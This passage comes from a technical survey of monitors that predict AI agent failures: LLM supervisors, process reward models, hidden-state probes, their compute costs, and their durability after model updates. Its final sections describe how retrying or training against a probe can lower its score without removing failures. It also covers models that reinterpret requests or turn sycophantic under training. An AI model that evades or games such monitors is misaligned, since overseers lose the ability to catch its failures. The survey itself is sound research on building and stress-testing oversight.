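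With this system, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the language model's check of the final answer, 54.7% of runs gave correct answers and 13.4% gave fabricated ones.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from detecting failures. The weakest agents gained the most, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 19% to 39% correct, so advice from a stronger model may explain much of the improvement. No control group got the same advice at random moments. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer fabricated answers with the supervisor, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The supervision also takes a lot of extra compute, with an average of 6.4 supervisor calls for an agent that takes 11 steps.

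The system helped least when a tool silently returned only part of the data. In one such run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the rows it had received, when the true total was $48,750. The checks found no error because every value was consistent with the tool results. The supervisor acts only after an error message, so it never acted in 224 of 324 runs with this kind of fault. The fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A probe would face the same limit if nothing in the text showed that rows were missing, because the agent's hidden states would contain no sign of the missing rows either.

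Supervisors also depend heavily on their prompts. Gurram tested 17 combinations of judge and prompt, whose agreement with human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a small comparison by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read unfinished runs without any training examples and did far worse than PrefixGuard at predicting failure within three steps. Training can help language models monitor, as it did for the critic by Vasudev and colleagues and the restart monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, so this result doesn't show that they are poor monitors in general.

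### What a process reward model does

A process reward model scores the latest step of a partial solution. It usually reads text, so the information argument applies to it as it does to any other output-based monitor. It is trained on a label for each step, whereas most failure monitors are trained only on the outcome of the whole run.

One source of step labels is people, who mark each step as valid or invalid. Another is to sample several continuations from the end of a step and count how many reach a correct answer. With K continuations, of which the j-th has outcome Yⱼ (1 if correct, 0 if not), the label is

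p = (1/K) Σ Yⱼ.

If three of eight continuations succeed, the step's label is 0.375. These sampled continuations are called rollouts in this literature, although in agent papers the word can also mean a complete run.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that human labels and rollout-based labels measure different things. A model can make an invalid step, notice it and still get the right answer. A person would mark that step as wrong, but rollouts would show that it did little harm. A valid step can also lead into an approach that the model never manages to finish.

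Developers use a process reward model's scores mainly for reranking and search. In reranking, the language model writes several complete solutions and the system keeps the one with the best scores. In search, the system scores partial solutions as the language model writes them, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. Both uses compare attempts at the same task, so a probe would need a high within-task AUROC to do either.

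Rollout labels are much more expensive for agents than for maths problems. The researchers have to restore the browser, database or code repository after each step and then let the agent work to the end. For a single 50-turn run with eight continuations after every turn, the agent would take

8 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 9,800 turns,

or as many as 196 complete runs. Checking fewer steps reduces this cost. On maths problems, Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that narrows down the failing step by repeated halving. It needed rollouts at an average of only 6.6 points per solution and came within two steps of the reference answer in 80.4% of cases. The search used the same rollouts that had defined the reference, however, so fresh rollouts would probably agree less often.

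### Can a probe score steps?

A probe trained on step labels would be a process reward model that needs very little compute. Subhnil and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using the models' written solutions to hard maths problems. The models worked without tools, so the results may not carry over to agents.

They split each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and used rollouts to find the step after which the model could no longer recover. A single low success rate isn't enough, because a later step may have a higher one. They therefore take the best rate from step t onwards,

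V*ₜ = max(pₜ, pₜ₊₁, …),

and define the failing step as the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. For example, if the rates from step 0 (before any reasoning) to step 5 are 0.625, 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0, then V* is 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0. The failing step is step 4, even though every continuation from step 2 failed.

This separates wrong solutions that are hopeless from the start, those that become hopeless partway through, and those that remain recoverable to the end. An operator would want to give up on the first kind, go back to an earlier step for the second, and try again for the third. Solutions that were hopeless from the start made up more than half of the wrong solutions for both models.

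The probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had required in advance.

The probe was much less useful for finding the failing step. Failing steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probe with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. With the 4-billion-parameter model, they trained a probe directly on the failing steps, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. With the larger model, they tested only a probe trained on rollout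 success rates, and it also did worse than the rule.

That last probe is the closest to a process reward model. Its average absolute error in predicting the success rates was larger than the error from always predicting zero. This may be partly because absolute error favours predicting zero when many of the rates are zero.

Better probes seem possible. The labels were very noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 rollouts at about every second step. For about half of the solutions, the researchers also used an earlier step's hidden state in place of the final step's. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels limited the probes more.

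A probe's training also affects which failures it detects. The ordinary correctness probe missed 81% of the larger model's solutions that became hopeless partway, but only 47% of those that stayed recoverable. A probe trained partly on rollout success rates used the same hidden states but ranked the two groups in the opposite order. An operator therefore can't assume that a low correctness score also indicates which response will help.

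### Finding the failing step in an agent's run

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies probes to Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators marked the earliest step that caused each failure. A separate small model reads the transcript, and a logistic probe scores that model's hidden state at the end of each step. The highest-scoring step is the prediction. Because the probe doesn't use the agents' own hidden states, the method also works for agents based on closed models.

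The table shows how often each method identified the right step. The ranges cover seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and five large closed ones.

| Method | Short runs (9 steps on average) | Long runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, best prompt for each | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Small models, probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Small models, altered activations | 22–38% | 11–29% |
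| Large closed models, prompted | 43–52% | 25–39% |

In the third row, the researchers changed the small models' activations so that the models' written answers followed attention patterns that pointed to the failing step.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the small models encode information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. The probes clearly beat prompting the same models, but the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled transcripts and the prompted models weren't. The researchers also didn't compare the probes with a rule that uses only a step's position. In the maths experiment, such a rule matched or beat every individual probe, so some of the probes' accuracy here could come from learning where in a run the marked errors usually fall.

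The best prompted closed model narrowly beat the best probe on both test sets. The percentages imply sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so the lead was three runs in each. Zheng and colleagues trained probes at two places in every layer. With so few test runs, the best of these many probes could score a few points higher by luck, unless the researchers chose it using other data.

This method diagnoses runs that are known to have failed. The probe could score each step as soon as it appears, but the highest-scoring step is only known at the end, and even a successful run has one. To use the scores as an alarm, an operator would need a threshold and a false-alarm rate from successful runs, and the study includes no successful runs.

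### What each monitor requires

The published figures for these monitors come from different tasks, agents and measures, so they can't show which monitor is best. Huang and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Kaynar and colleagues didn't test a hidden-state probe on their runs. Subhnil and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues tested probes as step scorers but didn't compare them with a trained process reward model. Gao's experiment with a browser agent is the closest to a like-for-like test on agents' task failures, and it found no clear gain from adding hidden states to the visible information. Ruan and colleagues also compared monitors on a shared set of runs, but their text-free baseline used only five simple numbers.

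| Monitor | What it reads | When it can raise an alarm | Labels it needs | Access it needs | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Tool errors and values in the answer | After an error or before the answer goes out | None | Transcript | Misses plausible errors that no rule covers |
| State machine of actions | Order and type of actions | After any action | Outcomes of runs | Log of actions | Ignores most of the content |
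| Small model trained on step text | Words in each step | After any step | Outcomes of runs | Transcript | May recognise tasks rather than failing runs |
| Language model as supervisor | Whole transcript | Before or after any action | None | Transcript and a capable second model | Expensive, and may object to correct work |
| Process reward model | Text up to the current step | After any step | A label for each step | Transcript, plus a restorable environment for rollout labels | Labels are costly and noisy |
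| Probe on the agent | Agent's hidden states | Before or after any action | Outcomes of runs or correctness of calls | Agent's internals | Early scores may reflect only task difficulty |
| Probe on a separate reader | Hidden states of a model that reads the transcript | After any step, but tested only on finished runs | Marked failing steps | Transcript and an open model | Few labelled runs, and no known false-alarm rate |

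## What does it cost to build and run a probe?

A probe needs almost no computation, because the agent's model has already produced the hidden states. Most of the effort goes into getting those hidden states out of the software that runs the model and collecting labelled runs to train the probe on.

### The arithmetic

A logistic probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers does 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,200 operations per reading. To process one token, a language model needs about two operations per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is

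2 × 7 billion = 14 billion operations,

or about 1.7 million times as many as the probe. The monitor by Ruan and colleagues also reads only one token per turn, so its share of the total is smaller still.

Some probes need much more computation. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads every layer at every token. The paper calculates that with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. The table compares these figures with the computation needed to run a separate language model as a monitor.

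| What runs | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | 8,200 |
| Probe on 46 layers | 377,000 |
| Monitor with 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 billion |
| Monitor with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| Agent with 7 billion parameters | 14 billion |

A text monitor with 0.6 billion parameters, like the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested, would add about 9% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter agent if it processed each token once. For an agent with 400 billion parameters, it would add only 0.15%. A probe still uses far less computation than a small text monitor, but with a large agent, choosing the probe reduces total computation very little.

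### Getting the hidden states out

Gao measured the delay from capturing one layer's hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B. Any delay was too small to detect with one request at a time, and it was 0.067% with eight. The captured states took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the text. These figures don't include the probe itself.

Capturing hidden states is harder in software designed to serve many users quickly. Ruan and colleagues obtained hidden states by replaying recorded runs, but for live use they suggest vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Since version 0.18, vLLM can save the hidden states of chosen layers while it handles a request.

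The main difficulty is the amount of data. Schmitt-Ulms's March 2026 post, *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, gives the example of four layers of Qwen3-8B on a text of 8,000 tokens. At 4,096 numbers per token per layer and two bytes per number, the hidden states take up 268 MB, which is too much to send back with the model's answer. The server also has to reserve GPU memory for the hidden states of all the requests it is handling.

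vLLM solves this by reusing a feature meant for something else. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which speeds up generation. Some draft models need the large model's hidden states, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. The new feature sets up a dummy draft model that only stores the hidden states it receives, and another component writes them to a file.

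The first version could hold up the server while it wrote files, and it saved hidden states only for the prompt. A probe that reads the last token of the agent's action would therefore have needed another request with that action in the prompt. According to vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, the server now writes files in the background and can also save hidden states for generated tokens if operators request it.

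The files still contain far more than a failure monitor needs. Saving one layer for 8,000 tokens produces about 67 MB per request, of which a last-token probe uses 8 KB. An agent that takes 50 turns at that length would write over 3 GB. vLLM recommends keeping the files in memory rather than on disk and deleting them soon after use.

Another limitation, according to Ruan and colleagues, is that the operator has to switch off chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that the server can work on other users' requests in between. Agents' prompts grow with every turn, so without chunked prefill one long run could delay everyone else. It isn't entirely clear whether the restriction still applies. Schmitt-Ulms lists chunked prefill among the features that the design supports. The vLLM documentation still has a warning that it is incompatible, although the example commands no longer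 switch it off.

An operator can avoid moving most of this data by calculating the score inside the serving software and sending out only the score. This requires custom code, and Schmitt-Ulms warns that modifications to vLLM take a lot of work to maintain because its internals keep changing. Detectors that use other internal values, such as the neurons in PRISMS, would need a different capture tool or custom code. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* describes one such tool, which records about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM does, according to its developers.

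Nobody seems to have measured how much all this adds to the cost of running a failure monitor, so the token savings that Ruan and colleagues reported do not account for these expenses.

### Who can read the hidden states?

A customer who uses a closed model through an API (an interface for sending text to a model and getting text back) cannot access the hidden states that a probe needs. A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company has the same problem unless the company turns on hidden-state extraction.

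The provider could run a probe for such a customer and return its score with each answer, but the provider would need to know which of the customer's runs had failed before it could train the probe. The customer could instead host an open model, but would have to pay for the hardware and perhaps accept a weaker agent.

A third option is to pass the transcript through a separate open model and probe that model's hidden states, as Zheng and colleagues did to find the failing step in a run. This removes the probe's main computational advantage, because the second model runs only to supply the probe with hidden states. If it has 7 billion parameters, each token takes 14 billion operations instead of a few thousand.

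The customer can also use information that the API does provide. Ruan and colleagues tested five simple numbers, such as token counts and average token probabilities. At a 95% success-recall target, using them saved 24.8% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, compared with 42.2% for the hidden-state probe. Some APIs don't return token probabilities, so their customers would have even less information to use.

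### Collecting the runs and training the probe

The six main tests by Ruan and colleagues used 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment, or 4,800 in total. If each run takes nine minutes, as failed coding runs did on the laptop that Pham and colleagues used, 800 runs take 120 hours on one machine. If no program can check the results, a person has to judge whether each run succeeded. At five minutes per run, judging 800 runs takes another 67 hours.

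Replaying the runs is quick by comparison, because the model can process recorded text in parallel instead of writing it one token at a time. If the average run has 30,000 tokens, replaying 800 runs through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about

2 × 7 billion × 24 million = 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about an hour. The training data for the probes is also small, at about 39 MB for six readings from each of the 800 runs.

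Most of this work has to be repeated for a new model. Its hidden states may have a different length, the best layer to probe may be different, and it may fail on different tasks. The old runs can't show how often the new model fails, so the operator needs new runs to train the probe and set its threshold. An operator who switches models often would therefore spend much more on a probe than the cost of running it.

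Labels for misuse probes can be easier to produce. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* trained its probe on artificially generated conversations that a larger classifier had scored for harmfulness. Using more than about a quarter of the available data didn't improve the probe. Labels for task failure are harder to produce this way because they depend on what a particular agent does in a particular environment.

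Training also becomes expensive when the probe uses every token of a long text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced this problem with prompts of up to a million tokens (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A single layer's hidden states for a million-token prompt take up about 8 GB at 4,096 numbers per token. The full set of hidden states didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out, and training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts.

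They found a cheaper solution by changing how the probe combines token scores. The probe they selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each sliding window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. This keeps hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens from diluting the score of a short harmful passage. Trained only on short prompts, this probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long ones. The error rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An agent's run can also be very long, but a monitor that reads one token per turn avoids the problem.

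### Screening with a probe and checking with a larger model

A probe doesn't have to be accurate enough to stop an agent by itself. In a two-stage design, the probe screens everything, and a more expensive model checks only what the probe flags. If c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ the cost of a check by the larger model and q the share of cases that the probe flags, the expected cost per case is

c₁ + q × c₂.

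Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 100 are wrong. The operator sets a loose threshold, and the probe flags 90 of the wrong calls and 180 of the 900 correct ones. The larger model then checks the 270 flagged calls. If each check costs one cent and the probe's cost is negligible, the total is $2.70, compared with $10 for checking every call.

Suppose also that the larger model rejects 80% of wrong calls and 5% of sound ones, regardless of the probe's score. The two stages together catch 72 wrong calls and block 9 sound ones. The larger model alone would catch 80 and block 45. Compared with running the larger model alone, the two-stage setup misses eight more wrong calls, but it costs about a quarter as much and blocks 36 fewer sound calls.

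How much this design saves depends on how common failures are. With π, d and f again standing for the failure rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate,

q = πd + (1 − π)f.

The probe in the example would flag 21% of calls if 1% were wrong, and 55% if 50% were wrong. The design therefore saves less on an agent that fails often, because the larger model has to check most of the failures.

McKenzie and colleagues were among those who showed in 2025 that a probe can screen cases for a larger model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures from live traffic. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. If the second model's cost is set to 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the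 share the paper reports.

Anthropic's researchers then replaced the small model with a probe, which forwarded 5.5% of traffic. The formula now gives about 0.055, a nearly eightfold reduction, which matches the paper's figure of roughly eight. The paper gives more prominence to a 40-fold reduction, which compares the new system with an older single classifier. Better models and faster software account for a good part of that difference, so the eightfold figure better measures the probe's contribution.

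Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead of one. Their system accepts prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only those in between to a language model. For an agent that fails often, this could use less compute than Anthropic's design, because the larger model wouldn't have to check the obvious failures. However, the operator would have to trust the probe's highest scores, which may be unreliable if an early probe mostly detects hard tasks.

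Their probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared it with, and its error rate was 2.64%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy.

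### What developers run in production

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect people trying to use the model for cyberattacks, according to Kramár and colleagues. The published experiments cover only the user's input, including multi-turn conversations, and don't test whether a probe could raise an alarm while the model is partway through a task.

Anthropic's system is closer to a live agent monitor because it scores the conversation while the model is writing. It smooths out isolated high scores with a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. When the probe passes a conversation on to the larger classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In tests on recorded attacks, the combination worked better than either alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

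Anthropic tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system's decisions did not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of requests. The target was again misuse, specifically help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Neither company's paper describes a probe that predicts whether an agent will fail its task. Their results are good evidence that a developer can afford to run probes on a very large number of requests. They are much weaker evidence about the cost of a failure monitor. Almost all of the companies' traffic is harmless, so the larger model rarely has to run, whereas many agents fail on a large share of their tasks.

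## Do probes keep working when tasks change, models are updated or systems are optimized against them?

When tasks change or the model is updated, a probe often still scores failures higher than successes, but its threshold may no longer give the false-alarm rate the operator chose. New data can usually fix this. Optimization against the probe is a harder problem, because a system that retries or trains until the probe raises no alarm tends to keep the failures the probe misses. Nearly all the measurements come from probes for harmful requests, dishonesty or factual errors, so applying the results to agents' failures takes some guesswork.

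### New tasks and longer runs

Probes seem to keep working when a task changes only superficially. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that detect when a model matches someone in a text with the wrong obligation. The researchers trained the probes once, then tested them with unfamiliar names and obligations, unfamiliar distracting text, and more interfering material. Under each change, the probes detected errors better than the models' own confidence did in all six models, with a mean advantage of 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, they kept the advantage in five of the six. But the task itself stayed the same, and beating a model's own confidence doesn't show that a probe would beat a monitor that reads the text.

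No one seems to have measured how well a failure probe works after an agent gets new tools. In the closest test, Tatsat and Shater used a probe to predict whether a step needs a tool. On a second benchmark, the probe beat one agent's own decisions but not the other agent's.

A probe can also work less well on runs longer than those it was trained on, even if it reads only one token per turn and so avoids the difficulty Kramár and colleagues had with very long prompts. If all its training runs ended within ten turns, for example, its training data included no hidden states like those at turn 40.

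Even if a probe still ranks runs well on new tasks, the scores of successful runs may shift. A shift of this kind raised false alarms to nearly twice the allowed level in Gao's AgentDojo test. The operator then needs successful runs of the new tasks to reset the threshold, though the probe's weights may not need to change.

### After a model update

Operators often modify a model after training a probe on it. They may quantize it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tune it, often by training a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models and tested them unchanged after twelve such updates. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among similar-looking safe ones.

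| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, separate or merged into the model | 1,440 | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization hardly affected the probes, but fine-tuning damaged nearly half of them. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, but in only 8% of tests of probes for unsafe prompts. The 2,520 tests cover just eight pairings of a model with a property to detect, each with six layers and five training samples, so they provide far fewer than 2,520 independent results.

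In one of Duan's smaller checks, which covered 12 tests, AUROC fell by 0.082 when the probe read the model's response, compared with 0.030 when it read the prompt. The larger drop is a concern for failure monitors because they often read the agent's own action.

In other studies, the loss in probe performance after model updates ranged from serious to negligible. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC after fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes from four base models worked about as well on the instruction-tuned and distilled models built from them, with changes between −0.011 and +0.027 on one set of prompts. The studies used different kinds of fine-tuning, and nobody has isolated why their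 results differ.

### A stable AUROC can hide a broken threshold

Suppose the scores of harmless cases, before the sigmoid, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed, but 9.2% of harmless cases exceed the threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found large shifts of this kind. The study made 18 comparisons between public models before and after an update, using probes for harmful prompts with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. In the worst case, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned one raised the false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

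The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. Eight of those 10 were in the first group of nine, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. In the second group of nine, nearly all the updates started from a model that already followed instructions, which is closer to what an operator would face. The rate at least doubled in two of these comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

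Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is perhaps the most worrying result. False alarms also fell, to about 5% of their earlier rate, so an operator who noticed only that alarms had become rarer might have taken the change for an improvement.

Checking AUROC after an update would miss nearly all of these problems. Shire and Kim also tested a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts and scores them with both the old and the new model. If T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the new ones, the estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

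Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Q(x) is the share of a normal distribution above x. In the invented example, this gives about 9.2. Over a wider set of layers from the first group, the check found 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC found 1.9%.

### What has to be refitted?

The simplest fix is to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim recalculated it from the stored prompts' new scores, the false-alarm rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. Resetting the threshold doesn't help if the update has made the probe's ranking worse, because a new threshold doesn't change the ranking.

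A second repair, called realignment, keeps the old probe but translates the new hidden states for it. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a matrix A that maps each new hidden state h′ to the old one. The score is then

sigmoid(w·(Ah′) + b).

Duan found that realignment repaired all 111 damaged probes in one set of tests. A probe had to recover only half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired, but recovery was often nearly complete. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. However, realignment doesn't fix the threshold. With one way of fitting A, the false-alarm rate in Shire and Kim's experiments was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison.

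Retraining the probe on the updated model is the more thorough option. Across 42 of Duan's tests, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The retrained probes used the same layers as before, so an operator probably doesn't need to search for a new layer after an ordinary fine-tune.

| What has changed | Threshold | Probe weights | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Reset on new successful runs | Retrain if ranking has fallen | Little evidence |
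| Model quantized | Check | Usually keep | Keep |
| Model fine-tuned or replaced by a close successor | Reset | Realign or retrain if ranking has fallen | Probably keep |
| Different kind of model | Set from scratch | Train from scratch | Choose again |

Reusing old data to repair a probe after a model update is less useful for failure monitors than for probes that detect harmful prompts. A harmless prompt is still harmless after the update, so its label remains valid. But a successful run records the old agent's actions, and the new agent might have acted differently as early as turn 2. If the operator replays the old text through the new model, the resulting hidden states belong to actions that the new agent didn't choose. The operator therefore needs fresh successful runs to reset the threshold, at least 59 for a 5% false-alarm budget.

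Some probe designs may need less maintenance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also tests anchored probes, which describe a hidden state by its similarity to those of fixed reference texts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the version with one global set of references lost 0.001 to 0.012 AUROC after fine-tuning.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) comes closer to predicting failure, because its probes estimate whether a model will get a task right. With one design, a probe trained early in the model's training still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the finished model. With another, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The stable result is encouraging, but the probe may only be recognising hard questions, most of which stay hard as the model improves.

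### Retrying until a run passes

If the probe raises an alarm, an operator can discard the run and try again until one passes. This is a form of optimization because it selects runs with low failure scores, whether or not they are good.

Suppose 30% of attempts fail, and the probe detects 70% of failures with 5% false alarms. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts | Discarded | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
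| Failed | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Succeeded | 700 | 35 | 665 |

Of the 755 accepted runs, 90 are failures, or 11.9%. In general, with π for the failure rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

share of accepted runs that fail = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Allowing more retries doesn't change the failure rate among accepted runs. Allowing three attempts instead of one raises the chance that the probe accepts at least one from 75.5% to 98.5%, but 11.9% of the accepted runs still fail. That is much lower than the 30% failure rate without the probe, and it takes only 1.3 attempts per task on average. However, the probe has already missed all the remaining failures, so checking the accepted runs again with the same probe would find none of them.

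This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each has a 30% chance of failing, but real tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent fails 90% of the time on 25 of 100 tasks and 10% of the time on the other 75, which again averages 30%. Suppose also that the probe's detection and false-alarm rates are the same on every task. If the operator retries each task until a run passes the probe, 74% of the accepted runs fail on the hard tasks and 3.4% on the easy ones, or 21% overall.

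With a single attempt per task, the figure would still be 11.9%, because the probe would reject most attempts at the hard tasks and the operator would leave those tasks unfinished. If the operator instead retries those tasks until the probe accepts a run, that run is usually a failure.

An operator can also have an agent make N attempts and keep the one with the best score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this can fail when the score poorly approximates the real goal. A larger N gives more chances to find a good attempt, but also a bad one that the probe scores too well.

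Choosing among many candidates can still help if the probe is good enough. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B propose up to 256 ways to retract or correct each false claim it had made, and used probes to choose among them. The success rate rose with the number of proposals. At 256, choosing with probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own written ratings of the same proposals, as judged by a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

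### Training on the score

A developer can also use the probe while training the agent, for example with the reward

task reward − λ × (probe's failure score),

where λ sets how much the score counts. The agent can earn more by failing less often. But training can also lower a probe's score without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect. From the score alone, a developer can't tell which has happened.

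Using the probe to filter training data has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains a new agent on only the 755 accepted runs above, and the new agent reproduces their pattern exactly. It fails 11.9% of the time instead of 30%. But if the probe keeps missing the same kinds of failure, its detection rate falls from 70% to zero, and the failures it misses rise from 9% of all runs to 11.9%.

This sort of training is cheap, so developers have a reason to try it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built a reward probe from 3,766 labels that cost about $2.43. *SAEPO* (2026) assigns credit for a result to individual tokens using features from a sparse autoencoder that stays frozen throughout training.

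Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Gemma to make fewer false claims. Two monitoring probes found claims that were probably false. The model then maintained, retracted or corrected each one, and two reward probes scored its response. The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could change its score only by writing something different. Gemini had labelled the training examples for all four probes with the help of web search.

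The whole system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, while 13 came from the inserted corrections themselves and 35 from the rest of the answer becoming more careful after a correction was inserted. Without the training, the same monitor and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31%.

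The researchers checked several ways the improvement could be false. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), did about as well on standard benchmarks, and won 50.9% of blind comparisons with the original. The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, so the probes may have learned mistakes that the evaluation would also miss. The researchers did audit labels by hand.

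*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for the desired behaviour and refitted them after every update to the model. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes fitted to the trained models detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training. The honesty gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the version of each model with the highest MASK score.

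When the same method targeted harmful answers, the models became less harmful but almost never refused a request outright. Instead, they reinterpreted it or produced broken text, especially Mistral-7B. Training an agent against a failure probe could similarly teach it to avoid whatever looks like failure without teaching it to finish the task.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, tested data filtering. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, OLMo 3 became more likely to change its answer when a user objected. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a probe for this behaviour reduced the behaviour only slightly. Few individual examples showed the problem, and a language model judged under 1% of the examples to be excessively agreeable.

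Penalizing the model's preferences for depending on the probe's direction worked much better, keeping the behaviour near its earlier level while preserving most of the gains from training. The original direction's AUROC as a detector fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe remained perfect throughout.

### Safeguards

One proposed safeguard is to keep the monitoring probe out of the model's training. Prasad and colleagues did this with their two monitoring probes. After training, 85% of the monitor's alarms were correct and it caught 56% of the false claims, but these figures don't show whether training had weakened it. Fel and colleagues report that the original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward and did not directly adjust the hidden states behind it. In their experiments on harmful answers, rewards from a frozen copy of the model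 also worked better than continuously refitted probes. Keeping a second probe out of training preserves its accuracy but doesn't make it an independent check, because a probe fitted to the same data may still miss the same failures.

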